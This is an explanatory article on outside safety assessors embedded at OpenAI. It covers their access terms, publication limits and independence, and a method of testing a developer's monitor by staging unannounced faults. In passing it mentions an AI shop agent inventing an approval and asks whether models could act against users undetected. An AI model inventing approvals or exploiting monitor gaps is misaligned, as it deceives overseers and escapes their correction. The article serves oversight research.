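OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who contacts them. No assessor can read Slack, where OpenAI's employees discuss their work. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says only two of the four organisations seem to have permission to talk to employees at all.

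Apollo also needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing anything based on what an employee told it, unless it can establish the point independently. If an approved engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a weekend, for example, Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this or look for a gap in the monitor's records. If OpenAI declined and the records fell outside the agreed period, Apollo could publish only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

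Apollo calls this right to explain its limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential condition of the pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but Apollo can explain how the removal affects what readers can verify. In METR's pilot, by contrast, silent exits would have left readers unaware that anything was missing.

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, saying they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI disputes their account and says close work with independent safety organisations remains a core part of its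 approach.

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements what the three shared or whether it broke a reasonable rule. The effect on an assessment could be much the same either way. In a post that CNBC quoted, Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. An employee with doubts about a monitor may now decide that raising them with an assessor is too risky, even if the company would have allowed the conversation.

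### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

Critics say these terms fall well short of "employee-like access". An employee can normally talk to any colleague and read internal discussions, and doesn't have to leave after six weeks. All three dismissed researchers regard the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, although he welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the investigations are worthwhile. He adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he sees as an embedded evaluator's main job.

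Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and gives each assessor different terms. Different terms are reasonable when the tasks differ. OpenAI's final say over the evidence is a bigger problem, because the assessors most need to see whatever OpenAI would prefer not to show them.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving the assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the assessments also support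 its commitments under the White House accord.

The critics are right about Altman's phrase, but the programme gives outside testers material they rarely saw before, including training records and flagged behaviour. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. Researchers at Nightingale were also concerned that the limits could prevent a definitive finding. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, so its account needs confirmation from Apollo's own reports.

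### Comparing the terms

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the question | Raw data | Publication | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four developers | METR takes no fee | METR | Internal models with raw reasoning | METR decides; companies could remove facts or leave | One month |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | METR took no fee | Limited to one incident | Records of the agents' activity, but no use of the model involved | Published in August | Six days |
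| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Broad brief on safeguards and model behaviour | Employee-like access promised | No settled standard | Ongoing |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI supplies computing; any fee is unclear | Mostly Apollo, within agreed limits | Training results with available reasoning | Apollo, after removals | Four months |
| METR at OpenAI | METR takes no fee | Agreed run; METR sets priorities | Training attempts and monitoring records | After removals | First phase covers one run |
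| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI supplies computing; any fee is unclear | Agreed focus on OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests and results | Nothing on internal-only models | Six weeks |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Largely OpenAI's needs | Model activations during training | Some findings | Unclear |

No arrangement combines financial independence with employee-like access. Accenture has been promised the widest access but has the closest commercial ties, while METR takes no fee and has to negotiate over what it can examine.

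METR's independence has limits too. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that access to non-public models and some free computing give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. It shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. METR was not paid for its assessment of how far Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

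Donations may make outside assessors less dependent on developers for money. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. METR can therefore refuse developers' fees, but it cannot buy access to their internal models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says the companies have "all the bargaining power" and argues that only legal mandates would change this. Illinois, for example, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

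### Examining a monitor or running one

Apollo, METR and Transluce examine OpenAI's models, tests and monitors, but none of them runs its own live monitor on OpenAI's traffic. Goodfire comes closest because it brings its own software, but it will monitor training runs rather than customers' sessions, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Nothing in the published description of Accenture's role suggests that it runs a live monitor either. No outside assessor could therefore stop the shop's agent if it invented an approval.

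An assessor can still test how reliable the developer's monitor is by staging faults without warning the people who run it and counting how many trigger an alert. If each fault takes half a day to prepare and check, one person could stage 30 in three weeks. If the monitor caught 24 of them, its detection rate for such faults could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 92%. Six people could stage about 1,000 in four months, and if the monitor caught 800 of those, the range would narrow to between 77% and 82%.

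Such a result soon goes out of date, as Rein and Kaufman's did when OpenAI expanded its monitoring. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that embedded assessments run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Where this is not yet feasible, they suggest repeated visits of flexible length, with extra ones after serious incidents.

Charnock and colleagues would also reverse OpenAI's approach to access by giving assessors whatever they requested unless the developer had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to tell them. They accept that this puts trade secrets at greater risk, and suggest supervising assessors, limiting what they can take off site, and making them wait before working for a competitor. The developer could remove sensitive details from a report but not unfavourable findings, and the assessor would say whether any removal affected the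 conclusions.

A quarterly report would still be too slow if a monitor had stopped working. Charnock and colleagues propose that a senior employee be formally responsible for the developer's response, and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body. If that failed, particularly serious concerns would go to a government body. An assessor who found that a monitor had missed most of the faults staged to test it could then press for a repair at once.
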